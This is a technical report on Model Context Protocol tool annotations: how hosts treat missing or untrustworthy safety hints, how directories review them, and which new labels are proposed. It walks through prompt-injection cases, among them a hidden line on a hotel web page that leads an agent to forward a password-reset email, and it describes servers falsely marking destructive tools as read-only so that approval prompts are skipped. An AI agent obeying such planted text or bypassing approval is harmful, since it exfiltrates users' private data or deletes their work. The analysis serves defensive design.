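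The premise that a missing hint carries no information is therefore approximately true for now. If more developers of harmless tools start using the hints, a missing one would suggest that the developer could not honestly mark the tool as safe, which would strengthen the case for the cautious default.

### What a wrong guess costs

If a missing hint carries no information, a host that treats every unmarked tool as destructive will usually be wrong. Yao and colleagues listed every tool in 40 of their repositories and judged 319 of 1,519 (21%) to be destructive. The default makes sense only if the losses it occasionally prevents outweigh the many unnecessary questions it causes.

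A simple calculation gives a sense of the balance. Let *p* be the chance that an unmarked tool is destructive, *q* the chance that a call to a destructive tool is one the user doesn't want, *H* the harm from such a call and *c* the cost of answering a prompt. If the user always refuses unwanted calls, asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *q* × *H* > *c*.

With *p* at 0.21 and, for illustration, one unwanted call in a hundred, the harm would have to exceed the burden of about 480 prompts. At five seconds per prompt, that is 40 minutes of the user's time. Losing a customer database is far worse than that, though losing a scratch note probably isn't. The host can't tell from a missing hint which loss it risks, and the rare large losses account for most of the average harm.

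The balance is less favourable if agents call reading tools more often than deleting ones, which seems likely. If only 5% of calls to unmarked tools went to destructive ones, the harm would have to exceed nearly three hours of the user's time. Accidentally deleting shared work can still do more harm than that. The formula also assumes that people read each prompt with equal care, which becomes less plausible as they see more prompts. Yao and colleagues calculate that asking about every tool not marked safe would raise the share of harmless flagged tools that trigger a question from 32.5% to 82.6% in the 25 applications they studied.

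The difference in harm between the two mistakes is clearer for the open-world and idempotency hints, which do not mainly govern prompts. A host that wrongly assumes a tool is open-world wastes some computing time checking its output, but one that wrongly assumes the tool is closed-world may miss a planted instruction. If a host wrongly assumes that a payment tool is not idempotent, it has to check what happened before it retries, while the opposite mistake may charge the user twice.

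The asymmetry is weakest for agents that work unattended. Nobody is there to answer a prompt, so a needless one stops the task or becomes a refusal. A business that runs thousands of tasks overnight may lose more from these stoppages than from an occasional bad write. Its operators have a reason to label their own tools in advance, but the defaults are little help when the tools come from someone else.

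### Whether prompts lead authors to add hints

The cautious default would be easier to accept if it encouraged authors to describe their tools. An author whose search tool triggers a prompt every time can stop the prompts by adding one line, `readOnlyHint: true`. Model Context Protocol's advice to server authors fits this incentive. It recommends `readOnlyHint: true` for read-only tools, `destructiveHint: false` for additive ones and `openWorldHint: false` for closed-domain ones, each of which replaces a cautious default with a lower-risk value.

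Some developers do respond this way. In *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026), StackOne, which connects agents to business software, announced hints on all its tools. It complained that without them `list_contacts` and `delete_contact` looked identical to an agent, so the agent's operators had to approve everything or block all writes. StackOne's hints come from a new field that states each action's effects. The lvlup-sw documentation gives a similar motive for its hints, to let Cursor, Copilot and Codex approve its read-only tools automatically. Both vendors are describing their own products, so their accounts show that the incentive exists but not how common it is.

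The incentive to add hints seems to have been weak so far. The hints had been in the specification for 16 months when Trofimov and Novikov took their snapshot, and nearly half of the tools from outside the dominant publisher still had none. One likely reason is that few hosts reward the effort. Yao and colleagues traced 41 open-source hosts and toolkits, and they describe only VS Code and Codex CLI as skipping a prompt because of a hint. A tool author whose users work in the other hosts gains nothing by adding one.

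A stronger incentive might also produce careless hints, because an author who wants to get rid of prompts can mark every tool as read-only, even when that is false. We can't tell from the census how often this happens, because nobody checked the hints against what the tools do. The census does show how far a template can spread, since one combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covered 39.9% of all the tools, but only 7.3% without the dominant publisher. It also suggests some more individual labelling, since 76.7% of the servers that had several tools and sent any hints used more than one combination.

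### Other ways to fill the gap

When a label is missing, a host that has other evidence can use it to make different assumptions about different tools. OpenAI's GPT Actions, an older way to connect ChatGPT to web services, has a flag called `x-openai-isConsequential` for operations that need the user's confirmation. If a developer leaves it out, the default depends on the HTTP method, which specifies the kind of operation a web request is for. GET requests, which by convention only fetch data, are treated as not consequential, and all other requests are treated as consequential.

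Treating GET requests as read-only saves prompts for ordinary lookups while keeping the cautious assumption for most operations that change something. It fails if a web service changes data in response to a GET request. An MCP host can't make the same inference from the request type, because it sends the same `tools/call` message whether the tool reads a note or deletes it.

A host could instead guess from the tool's name and description, but the study by Yao and colleagues suggests that this would miss many dangerous tools. Their search program looked for verbs such as "delete", "send" and "deploy" in tool names, for descriptions that called an action permanent, and for destructive hints. It could also look for confirmation steps in the server's code, which a host normally can't see. In the 40 repositories that the researchers checked in full, the program found the definitions of 188 destructive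 tools but flagged only 54 of them as possibly destructive. A host can reasonably add a prompt when a tool's name is worrying, but it has little reason to skip one just because the name looks harmless.

The protocol could also make the hints compulsory. Model Context Protocol explains that they are optional to keep the barrier low for server authors, and acknowledges that coverage is uneven as a result. A requirement would eliminate missing hints, but an author in a hurry could satisfy it by copying the same four values into every tool, much as ToolUniverse's code does automatically. Every tool would then have hints, so the host could no longer tell which tools nobody had examined.

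## When a host can believe a hint

While Basil Hosmer's proposal for the hints was under review, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a host could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". He thought the information would be very useful if hosts could rely on it. Hosmer replied that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even the display title. The specification requires hosts to distrust hints by default but lets them rely on hints from servers they have grounds to trust. The MCP blog post that quotes both men describes this rule as a compromise.

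The compromise leaves host developers to work out what counts as a reason for trust. In July 2026, Model Context Protocol still listed how annotations relate to trust as an open question.

### Warnings and reassurances

A wrong hint can make a host too cautious or not cautious enough, and the second error can do much more harm. If an unknown server marks a harmless search tool as destructive, the user answers one unnecessary prompt. If it marks a file-deleting tool as read-only and the host believes it, the tool can delete files without the user's approval. A host can therefore act on a warning from any server, but it needs a reason to believe a hint that a tool is safe. According to the Model Context Protocol blog post, a read-only hint from an untrusted server gives a host nothing to act on.

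The value of a warning depends on what the host would do without it. A host that follows the schema's defaults already asks the user about every unmarked tool, so a reassurance could change its behaviour but a warning could not. Such a host loses nothing by taking Hosmer's advice. A host that normally runs unmarked tools gains from warnings, because it can ask about the tools that carry them. Under the schema, hosts must never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. If taken literally, this rule would forbid acting on those warnings, but it is hard to see what harm that would prevent, since the host would only be adding a prompt.

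One objection is that false warnings also make users less attentive, so each does more harm than wasting a few seconds. Suppose, with invented figures, that each needless prompt makes the user 0.1 percentage points less likely to catch an unwanted call at each of the next 50 prompts that matter. Twenty needless prompts would then do as much harm as leaving out one prompt at which the user would certainly have refused an equally harmful call. A single false warning is still much less harmful than a single false reassurance, but a host that shows hundreds of false warnings could lose the benefit of erring toward them.

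Accurate warnings can have the same effect. According to the *Claude MCPB Submission Guide* for an Excel server, all 22 of the server's tools are marked destructive. Each marking may be correct if every tool can overwrite something. But Claude, Anthropic's chat program, always prompts the user before running a destructive tool, so a user of this server would get the same prompt for a trivial change as for a serious one.

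The objection is a good reason to find better grounds for trust, but it doesn't make an unknown server's safety claims more believable. In the meantime, users can set their own permissions for tools they know. These rules take precedence over the hints, as Marc Nuri notes in *MCP Tool Annotations* (2025, updated 2026).

### Lies, mistakes and later changes

A dishonest author can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only, and the protocol doesn't prevent this. The host's only defences are what it knows about the author and any limits the user or host has placed on the server.

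Honest authors also get hints wrong. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer tried to work out why reviewers had objected to a server's hints. The likely cause was a tool marked `readOnlyHint: true` even though it created a session on the developer's own backend. The developer planned to change that hint to false and also set `destructiveHint` to false, because the tool only added records.

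Some mistakes cause only extra prompts. Version 1 of MCP's Python library expects the spelling `readOnlyHint`. According to Nuri, it accepts the newer spelling `read_only_hint` without an error but sends it under a name that hosts don't recognise. The host finds no hint and, if it follows the schema, uses the cautious default.

A hint can also become wrong after a user has approved the tool. Suppose a developer changes the code of their read-only `search_notes` tool so that it archives every note it finds, but forgets to update the hint. Checking the tool's definition again would not reveal the problem, because only the code has changed.

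### How often descriptions disagree with the code

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often developers describe their tools wrongly. It studied the text that a model sees (a tool's name, input format and description) rather than the hints. The sample was 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, drawn from an existing collection covering several MCP marketplaces.

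For each tool, the researchers' program gathered the code that would run, including helper functions up to three calls deep. A language model then compared the code with the tool's description. The researchers asked the model both whether the code and description matched and whether they conflicted, because the wording affected the answer. On real tools that people had labelled by hand, the model found only 47% of the mismatches with the first question alone. With the second, it found all of them but also wrongly flagged many accurate descriptions. When the two answers differed, the researchers used a third prompt to decide.

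Of 17,030 usable tool descriptions, 1,907 (11.2%) did not match the tool's code. The study's headline figure of 9.93% is lower because its total includes tools without a description. The study found at least one mismatch on 775 servers (35%).

The true rate is probably somewhat higher. The researchers checked 200 tools that the program had judged inconsistent and 200 that it had judged consistent, and found 8 errors in the first group and 5 in the second. The second error rate applies to about 15,100 tools, so scaling both rates up to the full sample removes about 76 false alarms but adds about 380 missed cases, for a total near 13%. This estimate is imprecise because the check found only five missed cases.

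These figures count mismatches between tools' descriptions and their code, not errors in hints. About three quarters of the mismatches concerned what the tool was for, and the most common type, at 35.4%, was a description that overstated what the code did. One tool was described as providing weather forecasts but looked up exchange rates. Its description was wrong, but `readOnlyHint: true` could still have been accurate.

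The remaining quarter, about 470 tools, had side effects that their descriptions left out. This group is more relevant to the hints because it includes undisclosed data transfers and changes to files or settings, though it also includes heavy use of computing resources, which no hint covers. An author who left a side effect out of the description might still have set the hint correctly or sent no hint.

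In one case, a trading tool would, according to its description, ask for the user's explicit approval before submitting an order, but the code submitted it immediately. A host that relied on the description might have skipped its own approval prompt.

The study counted mismatches regardless of the author's intent, so it can't show how many were lies. It does show that mismatches cluster, with 60% of them on the 183 servers (about 8% of the sample) that had three or more mismatched tools. A host or reviewer who finds one false statement on a server therefore has good reason to doubt the others. Comparing a hint with the tool's description is a weaker check than comparing it with the tool's behaviour, because the same author wrote the hint and the description. Yao and colleagues compared markings with behaviour and found that wrong "safe" markings affected only a small minority of destructive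 tools.

### Installation and common ownership

According to Model Context Protocol, most hosts treat any installed server as trusted and make no further distinctions. This has some merit, because it excludes servers the user never chose. But people usually install a server because they want what it does, and few will have read its code. Installing a server also means accepting all its tools at once, including ones its author has yet to write. A user who installs a calendar server may have good reason to think it is useful but almost no reason to think that all its read-only hints are correct.

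A host has much stronger grounds for believing a hint when the same company runs both the host and an internal server that supplies it. The company can read the server's code, correct its labels and control when it changes, and it has no motive to deceive itself. The blog post suggests that hints from such a server could drive company policy, while those from a random server on the internet would be informative at best.

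Ownership doesn't rule out mistakes, but it makes them easier to catch. Nuri develops the Kubernetes MCP Server, which lets agents manage clusters of machines that run Kubernetes. The server's tests include a saved copy of the full tool list, so any change to a hint shows up in code review. Reviewers still have to notice when a change to the code makes an existing hint wrong.

### Review by a directory

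Anthropic and OpenAI run public directories of MCP servers and require hints on the tools they list. Anthropic's directory policy requires all applicable annotations, in particular `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and a title. OpenAI requires `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` on every tool, each with a written justification. The justification can't override the hint. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* describes a developer who sends `readOnlyHint: false` but calls the tool "functionally read-only". The developer must correct the hint on the server.

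This is a stronger incentive than the chance of fewer prompts. In April 2026, Anthropic said that missing annotations were the most common problem with submissions and caused 30% of rejections. Its submission portal now flags tools that lack them.

Anthropic also rejects any tool that accepts both reading and writing requests, such as a general `api_request` tool with the method as an argument, so the developer has to split it into separate tools. A host can then run the reading tool without asking the user and still ask before running the writing tool, which a single set of hints on the combined tool would not allow.

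The two companies define the hints differently from the schema and from each other, as three common tools show.

| Tool | MCP schema | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a record to a private database | Not destructive | Not destructive | Destructive, if adding a record counts as modifying data |
| Sends an email that the user can't recall | Not destructive | Destructive | Not specified |
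| Searches files and writes a log entry | Unclear whether read-only | Not read-only | Not specified |

A server normally sends the same hints to every host, so its author may have to choose whose definition to follow. For these three tools, the stricter definitions do little harm because they lead to extra prompts. OpenAI's rule for `openWorldHint` is riskier because it sets the hint to false for a tool confined to a private account, even if another company hosts the account. That seems to cover a tool that searches the user's own mailbox, so another host that checked only open-world output would leave emails from strangers unchecked.

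The depth of review also varies. According to Anthropic, an automatic scan checks each submission for policy compliance, and by default the server then appears in the directory with a "Community" label. Anthropic selects some servers for a "Verified" label, and reviewers run a functional test of each tool on those servers. Anthropic says even this review "isn't a security audit". Tools run the same way under both labels, and read-only tools can run without a prompt for each call. This suggests that a hint no person has checked can remove a prompt as easily as one a reviewer has tested.

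OpenAI verifies the identity of the person or business behind a submission and may use automated scans or manual reviews. If the server requires a login, reviewers need a working one for a demonstration account. Hints that don't match a tool's behaviour are a common reason for rejection. This testing can catch honest mistakes such as the session-creating tool. It can't establish that a tool is read-only, because the hint covers every call the tool could receive and a reviewer makes only some of them. Verified identity gives the directory someone to hold responsible if users later report harm.

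### Changes after approval

A directory's approval applies to the server as it was on the day of the review. Anthropic lets developers add, change or remove a listed server's tools without resubmitting it. A July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* stated that there was "no scheduled re-review". The current page omits that sentence, and the directory policy provides for ongoing reviews but gives no schedule.

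OpenAI periodically fetches the tool definitions from each published server and compares them with the approved versions. A new tool becomes available only after it passes automated checks. If a developer changes an existing tool's description, input format or hints, users keep the old definition until the new one passes. A change from `readOnlyHint: false` to `true` therefore can't take effect before OpenAI has checked it.

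The comparison doesn't cover the server's code. OpenAI keeps a copy of the definition but not of the server, and every call goes to the live server. If the author of `search_notes` adds the archiving code without changing the hint, the old and new definitions are identical, so the comparison doesn't detect the change.

Holding back new definitions can delay an accurate warning. Suppose the author adds the archiving code and correctly changes the hint to `readOnlyHint: false` on the same day. Under OpenAI's rules, the new code runs at once, but ChatGPT keeps the old read-only hint until the update passes review. OpenAI tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the approved definition in the meantime. When an update will make a tool more dangerous, the author should publish the more cautious hint first and add the new code only once that hint is live. A host could also avoid the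 gap by accepting more cautious hints immediately and reviewing only changes that make a hint less cautious.

### Hints derived from code

Software can also compute the hints. StackOne derives them from a field in which each action declares one of five effects: read, write, delete, search or execute. Authors then make one choice instead of several, which should prevent contradictory pairs of hints. But a person or program still has to declare the effect correctly, because an action wrongly declared as "read" would get a consistent set of wrong hints.

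Analyzing the server's code would provide more independent evidence. Shi and Zhang's team built a program that can find many mismatches this way, although it also makes errors. A registry could run a similar check on a server that users install on their own machines, and tie the result to one exact version so that users run the same code the registry checked. For a remote server, a hint derived from the published code would again depend on the host trusting the operator to run that code.

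### Limits that hold when the hint is wrong

The Model Context Protocol distinguishes hints, which inform a decision, from contracts, which are enforced. If an application needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the blog post recommends network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach). Each kind of limit below can still allow some harm.

| Limit | What enforces it | What it stops | What it still allows |
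|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only credentials | The database or service behind the tool | Changes to the data in that service | Reading and disclosing private data |
| A server's read-only mode | The server itself | Calls to tools not marked read-only | Changes by a tool wrongly marked read-only |
| Network restrictions | A firewall or proxy outside the server | Connections to addresses not on the list | Leaks through a permitted address |
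| A sandbox | The operating system or similar software | Access to files outside the sandbox | Damage to files inside it |

A read-only mode uses the server's own hints to decide which tools to hide. In a setup that Nuri tested, the Kubernetes MCP Server offered 23 tools. A setting that hides destructive tools left 17, and read-only mode left 15 because it also hid two tools that only add things. A model can't call a hidden tool even if a planted instruction persuades it to try, so this mode protects against prompt injection in a way that a hint alone can't. GitHub has a similar mode, which about 17% of users turn on, according to Model Context Protocol. That is a sizeable minority for a setting that blocks every write, and many of the other users presumably need an agent that can make changes.

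A read-only mode still depends on the server's author, who could dishonestly ignore the setting or mistakenly label a tool as read-only, leaving it available. The Kubernetes server also has a read-only tool that returns the login details for the cluster. Nuri warns that an agent able to run other commands could use those details to make changes anyway. He advises leaving that tool out and giving the server an account with only the permissions the agent should have. The cluster then refuses any change outside those permissions, whichever tool or command attempts it.

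Enforced limits can't replace approval prompts when the user sometimes wants the dangerous action. An account that can delete "old draft" can usually delete "tax records 2025" too, and a sandbox can't determine which deletion the user asked for. But limits do reduce the damage a false hint can cause. With full permissions, a host that relies on a false `readOnlyHint: true` could lose a whole database. Read-only credentials for the same database prevent that loss, so the host can skip the prompt even for a server it knows little about, provided that leaking the data would do no serious harm.

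## What a fixed flag on one tool cannot express

Even an accurate hint from a trusted server can omit information the host needs. The server's author sets each hint once for the whole tool, without knowing what arguments a model will send or which other tools the user has connected. A true-or-false value also cannot show how much harm a call could do or whether anyone could repair it.

### When the effect depends on the input

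Suppose a tool called `run_query` sends a database any query the model writes. A query that begins with `SELECT` normally reads records, while `DROP TABLE` deletes a whole table. A shell tool, which runs any command on the user's machine, has an even wider range, from listing a folder to erasing a disk. Each tool's author has to choose one set of hints for all of its calls.

The tool's author can describe the worst case, which is the only accurate choice under the schema. But if nine queries in ten only read data, a host that follows the hints will show nine needless prompts for every useful one. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a formal proposal to change MCP by Sam Morrow of GitHub, describes the same problem with a `manage_files` tool that can read files as well as delete them, and adds that models may avoid tools marked destructive.

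Another answer is to split the tool into `read_query` and `write_query`, as Anthropic's directory requires. But `read_query` must then refuse every query that would change something. Checking for the word `SELECT` isn't enough, because in some databases a `SELECT` can call a function that changes data. A read-only database account is more reliable. Splitting also makes the tool list longer, and models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Splitting a shell tool this way would remove the generality that makes it useful.

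The host can also decide call by call, once it has the arguments. It can classify a command itself, with fixed rules or a second model. Morrow's proposal would let it query the server instead. Before calling `manage_files` with the action `read`, the host would send the tool's name and arguments in a `tools/resolve` request. The server would return the tool's full definition with hints for that call, here `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: false`, and the host could skip the prompt. For the action `delete`, the server would return `destructiveHint: true` and the host would prompt the user. The ordinary hints would still describe the worst case, for hosts that don't send the new request.

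The extra exchange delays each call, though the proposal's target is a response within milliseconds. It also gives the server the arguments before the user has approved anything. If a planted instruction had put private data in them, a dishonest server would already have that data when the approval prompt appeared. The server's answer is also a claim, so relying on it requires the same trust in the server as relying on any other hint. Even an honest server may be unable to predict the effect of a shell command that runs a downloaded script, so it would have to return the worst case again.

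Connor Peet of Microsoft supported the idea in his review but found a gap. The returned definition includes the tool's input format, and if that format differs from the original, the arguments the host has just sent may no longer be valid.

The same difficulty affects permissions. SamMorrowDrums explains that a GitHub tool needs special access to read a private repository but may not need it to read a public one. If the server can declare only one permission for the tool, it has to request access to private repositories even from a user who wants only public ones. The proposal leaves permissions for later, but the host could obtain them through the same request.

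### The lethal trifecta

Checking each call's arguments still doesn't reveal a danger that arises from several calls together. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that make data theft possible when one agent has them all. Model Context Protocol lists them as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

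Consider an agent with a mail reader, a web reader and a mail sender. The hints in the table follow the schema.

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `openWorldHint` | What it can supply to an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | True | n/a | True or false, depending on whether a mailbox counts as closed | Private data and untrusted content |
| `fetch_page` | True | n/a | True | Untrusted content and a way to send data out |
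| `send_mail` | False | False | True | A way to send data out |

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare a hotel's web page with the booking confirmation in their mailbox. Someone has hidden a line on the page telling the agent to find the latest password-reset email and forward it to an outside address. The agent fetches the page, searches the mailbox and forwards the email. A host that asks for approval only before using destructive tools will run all three calls without asking, even though every hint is accurate.

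A host could catch this version of the attack by asking the user before every call to `send_mail`. But the attacker could use the planted line to make the agent put the reset code in the address of a second web page. The attack would then need only the other two tools, which are both marked read-only. Removing the web reader instead wouldn't stop the attack either, because the attacker could plant the instruction in an email, and the two remaining tools would be enough.

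The hints on `fetch_page` stay the same even in an agent with no access to private data, where an attacker who planted an instruction could steal little. So the danger depends on which tools the agent has, and users often combine tools from several servers. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that combines a malicious description in a Google Calendar event with an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The calendar server's developer could not have known that the user would also install the code tool, and only the host has the full list of tools.

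### Recording what the agent has read

A host can keep track of what has entered a conversation and become stricter as the risk grows. A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested this approach, in which the host treats the conversation as "tainted" once the model has read untrusted content. It then blocks, or asks the user about, any later call that could send data out. In code, the host would update two marks after each result and check them before each call:

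```js
function afterResult(session, tool) {
  if (tool.readsPrivateData) session.hasPrivateData = true;
  if (tool.returnsUntrustedContent) session.tainted = true;
}

function mustAsk(session, tool) {
  return session.hasPrivateData && session.tainted && tool.canSendOut;
}
```

In the hotel example, fetching the page sets `tainted` and searching the mailbox sets `hasPrivateData`. The host then asks before `send_mail`, and also before a second `fetch_page`. Both marks have to last as long as the conversation, because the planted text remains in what the model reads. If the agent saves notes for a later conversation, the marks have to go with them. The host has to keep this record because each server receives only its own calls. MCP's July 2026 revision also removed the protocol-level sessions in which a server could have kept one.

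None of the three tool properties in the code is an MCP hint. The closest is `openWorldHint`, which covers both bringing in outside text and sending data out. No hint covers private data. A host that used only the existing hints could prompt the user before every open-world call after the first, so an agent that read 20 web pages for a research task would trigger 19 prompts. If the host could also detect that no tool had returned private data, it could skip all 19, assuming the user hadn't typed anything private.

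`openWorldHint` also misses hostile text in closed systems, such as a customer's support ticket or the planted note about the tax records. WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents in a browser, has a separate hint for this. The *WebMCPAnnotation interface* page in the documentation for Puppeteer, a browser automation library, lists an `untrustedContent` hint beside `readOnly`. Google's Chrome team advises sites to consider it for any tool that returns user-generated or outside content, according to Search Engine Journal's *The WebMCP Tools You Expose To Agents Can Be Used To Hijack*. A shop could therefore mark its product-review tool as read-only and also warn the agent that the reviews are untrusted.

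With tainting, a mail assistant's first search sets both marks, so the host asks for approval before the assistant sends any message or opens any web page for the rest of the conversation. Tainting avoids most prompts for agents that handle either private data or untrusted content but not both. It also doesn't guard against a planted instruction to delete something unless the host applies the stricter rule to destructive calls too.

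### Degree, sensitivity and undoing

The host can't tell from `destructiveHint: true` whether a tool deletes a scratch note or a customer database. It also can't distinguish moving a file to the bin from erasing it. `readOnlyHint: true` is equally accurate for a tool that reads the weather and one that reads medical records. A host that wants to ask the user for confirmation only in serious cases needs information beyond these flags.

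A single label often can't describe how hard an effect is to undo. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget by €100. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Despite this difference, the two booking tools could have identical, accurate hints.

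Their paper lists eight ways the outside world can end up in a state that doesn't match the task's outcome, even if the individual calls worked. The table gives an example of each and what the host would need from the tool or service to prevent it.

| Anomaly | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent pays an invoice twice | A way to recognise a repeat of the same payment |
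| Missing effect | The agent completes an order whose payment never went through | A reliable report of the payment's status |
| Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund for a payment that may never have happened | The same report, before the refund |
| Residue | The agent abandons a trip but still holds a non-refundable ticket | A way to cancel, or to hold before buying |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out before approval, which a manager then denies | A trial run or a temporary hold |
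| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that the agent later gives up | A record of which actions depend on others |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same file | Coordination between them |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | Control over when others can see the offer |

The existing hints do little to help with the duplicated payment. If the confirmation of a `pay_invoice` call never arrives, an agent that retries may pay the invoice twice, one that assumes success may leave it unpaid, and one that requests a refund may get money back for a payment that never happened. The host can tell from `idempotentHint: false` that retrying is risky, but the hint gives it no way to find out whether the first call paid the invoice.

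Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the MCP hints can't fully express any of the eight remedies and can partly express only the one for duplicates. Tasks, an MCP extension for long-running work, would let the host check whether a payment had finished. But cancelling a task doesn't undo it, and the connection can fail before the host receives the reference it needs to check the task's status.

More flags would solve only part of this. Whether two updates conflict depends on both updates and the file they change, so one tool's author can't declare it alone. The paper leaves formal proofs of its limits to future work. It also doesn't measure how often the eight failures occur, so it is better evidence of what the hints leave out than of how much damage results.

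### The open proposals

Several proposals would fill some of these gaps. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists four that had reached draft status by April 2026. Three others, each for a single new hint, had no sponsor when the maintainers reviewed them in March.

| Proposal | What it would add | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-1862, Tool Resolution | Hints for one particular call, which the host requests beforehand | Draft |
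| SEP-1913, Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | Labels on requests and results, including sensitive or private data and signs of malicious activity | Draft |
| SEP-1984, Comprehensive Tool Annotations | Further hints for company governance and user interfaces | Draft |
| SEP-2417, Model Preferences for Tools | Model preferences attached to tools | Draft |
| SEP-1487, SEP-1560 and SEP-1561 | `trustedHint`, `secretHint` and `unsafeOutputHint` | No sponsor |

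SEP-1913, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, comes closest to supporting the record of what an agent has read. Its labels would apply to results as well as tools, so if a search returned one private document and nine public ones, each could have its own label. The labels would also persist as data moved from one tool to another. Kapil Sharma of Microsoft wrote a trial Python library for the proposal, described in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* (kapil8811). The library includes categories for health, personal and financial data, an example clinic server with eight labelled tools, and code that applies a policy before a call. The labels still come from the server, so a dishonest server could mark planted text as harmless.

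Morrow and Reichel lead the Tool Annotations Interest Group, which the MCP project set up in 2026 to consider the proposals together. The group can recommend changes but not make them. In late November, Model Context Protocol still listed three open questions: whether hints should change between calls, whether results should have hints, and whether a few hints are better than a large vocabulary.

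By then, the Model Context Protocol index listed none of the seven proposals as accepted or final. The next version of the specification is due on 30 March 2027, and the protocol's roadmap does not include new safety hints among its deliverables. A roadmap item called "primitive annotations" concerns the labels for a piece of content's audience and priority.

A proposal that is off the roadmap can still be accepted, but it faces a longer wait and a higher bar. Under the Model Context Protocol's current rules, a working group or the project's core maintainers must sponsor a proposal before its formal review. The annotations group is an interest group, which can't sponsor proposals, so it would normally have to start a working group first. The proposal then needs a working prototype and votes from more than half of the core maintainers. For the March release, the vote has to finish by mid-January,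 about two and a half months earlier.

### Five questions for a new hint

In March 2026 the MCP maintainers published five tentative questions for judging proposals:

1. What would a host do differently because of the hint?
2. Does the host have to trust the server for the hint to be useful?
3. Could `_meta`, a field where developers can already put their own labels, do the job?
4. Does the hint help the host reason about combinations of tools?
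5. Is it a hint or an enforced contract?

With a hint for untrusted content, like the one in WebMCP, a host could mark the conversation as tainted when a tool with the hint runs. It could act on that warning even if it didn't trust the server. The hint helps with combinations of tools, and it remains useful if some servers get it wrong. A user who needs a guarantee that data can't leave would still need enforced limits. A private label in `_meta` would work for a company that runs both the host and the server, but other hosts would ignore a label they didn't recognise.

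The remedies for duplicated payments and the other anomalies do worse on the fifth question. A promise to recognise a repeated payment is useless if the server breaks it, so it is a contract. Under Model Context Protocol, contracts would belong in the systems that control access, carry messages or run the tools. Trofimov and Novikov also call for contracts between agents and tools, without claiming that more true-or-false hints would be enough.

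### A small vocabulary or a richer one

One argument for having few hints is that the existing ones get little use. According to the maintainers, in March 2026 no MCP host let users filter tools by their hints or showed the hints in its approval prompts. Developers of autonomous agents often see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes. Server authors already leave many tools unlabelled, and more fields would give them more to omit or copy from a template. Each added hint also triples the number of possible combinations, because it can be true, false or missing. Four hints give 81 combinations, of which the census by Trofimov and Novikov found 66 in use, and six hints would give 729.

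Companies that use MCP want a richer set of labels, because their policies depend on distinctions the four hints don't capture. A rule such as "never send medical records outside the company" requires the host to identify both the records and the tools that can send them. Better labels could also reduce prompts, as in the research task where 19 became unnecessary.

Any new hint would also need a default, because existing tools would initially lack it. If a private-data hint defaulted to false, a host would not treat an unmarked mail reader as a source of private data. If it defaulted to true, the host would treat every unmarked tool as a source and could reduce prompts only as authors added the hint. Defaulting to true is safer, but it would bring benefits slowly if authors adopted the new hint as unevenly as the old ones.

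The strongest candidates are therefore the labels that would let a host detect the trifecta: whether a tool returns private data, whether its results may contain untrusted text, and whether it can send data out. Each would change a specific decision, and the existing hints cover them poorly or not at all. Finer grades of destructiveness are harder to justify, because authors would have to agree on what counts as serious and hosts would need a rule for each grade. Companies that need such grades can try them in `_meta` first, where a poor choice affects only their own tools.

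## How applications turn hints into approval prompts

Each host has a rule that takes a tool's hints and returns one of three results: run the call, ask the user, or refuse. The protocol leaves this rule to the host, and products that can connect to the same servers have chosen very different ones. Three tools on a notes server show the differences:

- `list_notes`, which its author has marked `readOnlyHint: true`
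- `delete_note`, which has no hints
- `create_note`, which its author has marked `destructiveHint: false` and `openWorldHint: false`

For open-source hosts, the best evidence is the code. Yao and colleagues had an AI coding agent trace what happens to an ordinary tool call in a fresh install of each of the 41 hosts and toolkits they studied. A second agent, from a different vendor, retraced 20 of them and agreed with the first on all 20.

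### Rules that ignore the hints

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, prompts the user for approval before every MCP call, as do the code editor Zed, the coding assistant Continue and the chat application Jan. The prompt appears for `list_notes` as well as `delete_note`. A false hint can't bypass it because the host never checks the hints, but the user has to respond to a prompt even for harmless lookups.

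Cline and the agent application Goose run all three tools without asking. In a default setup, 32 hosts have no approval step, including these two and all 16 toolkits for building agents. Toolkit developers can't know whether the finished application will have a user to ask, so most of them leave approval to whoever builds it. Seven of the toolkits, including Google ADK and Pydantic AI, have a dedicated approval option that is off by default. Five others let the developer insert code before each call, and four offer neither.

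Three applications in the same group check for particular dangers instead. LobeHub prompts for blacklisted shell commands and for paths to files that hold credentials. Cherry Studio prompts for certain tools on its own file server, which is off by default. Kilo Code prompts in its planning and question modes but not in its default coding mode. In a default setup, all three would run `delete_note` without a prompt.

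### Rules that read the hints

VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asks the user for approval before calling a tool unless the tool is marked read-only or its server runs in a sandbox. It therefore runs `list_notes` without a prompt and asks about the other two. The destructive hint doesn't affect this rule, so a tool with the contradictory hints `readOnlyHint: true` and `destructiveHint: true` also runs without a prompt.

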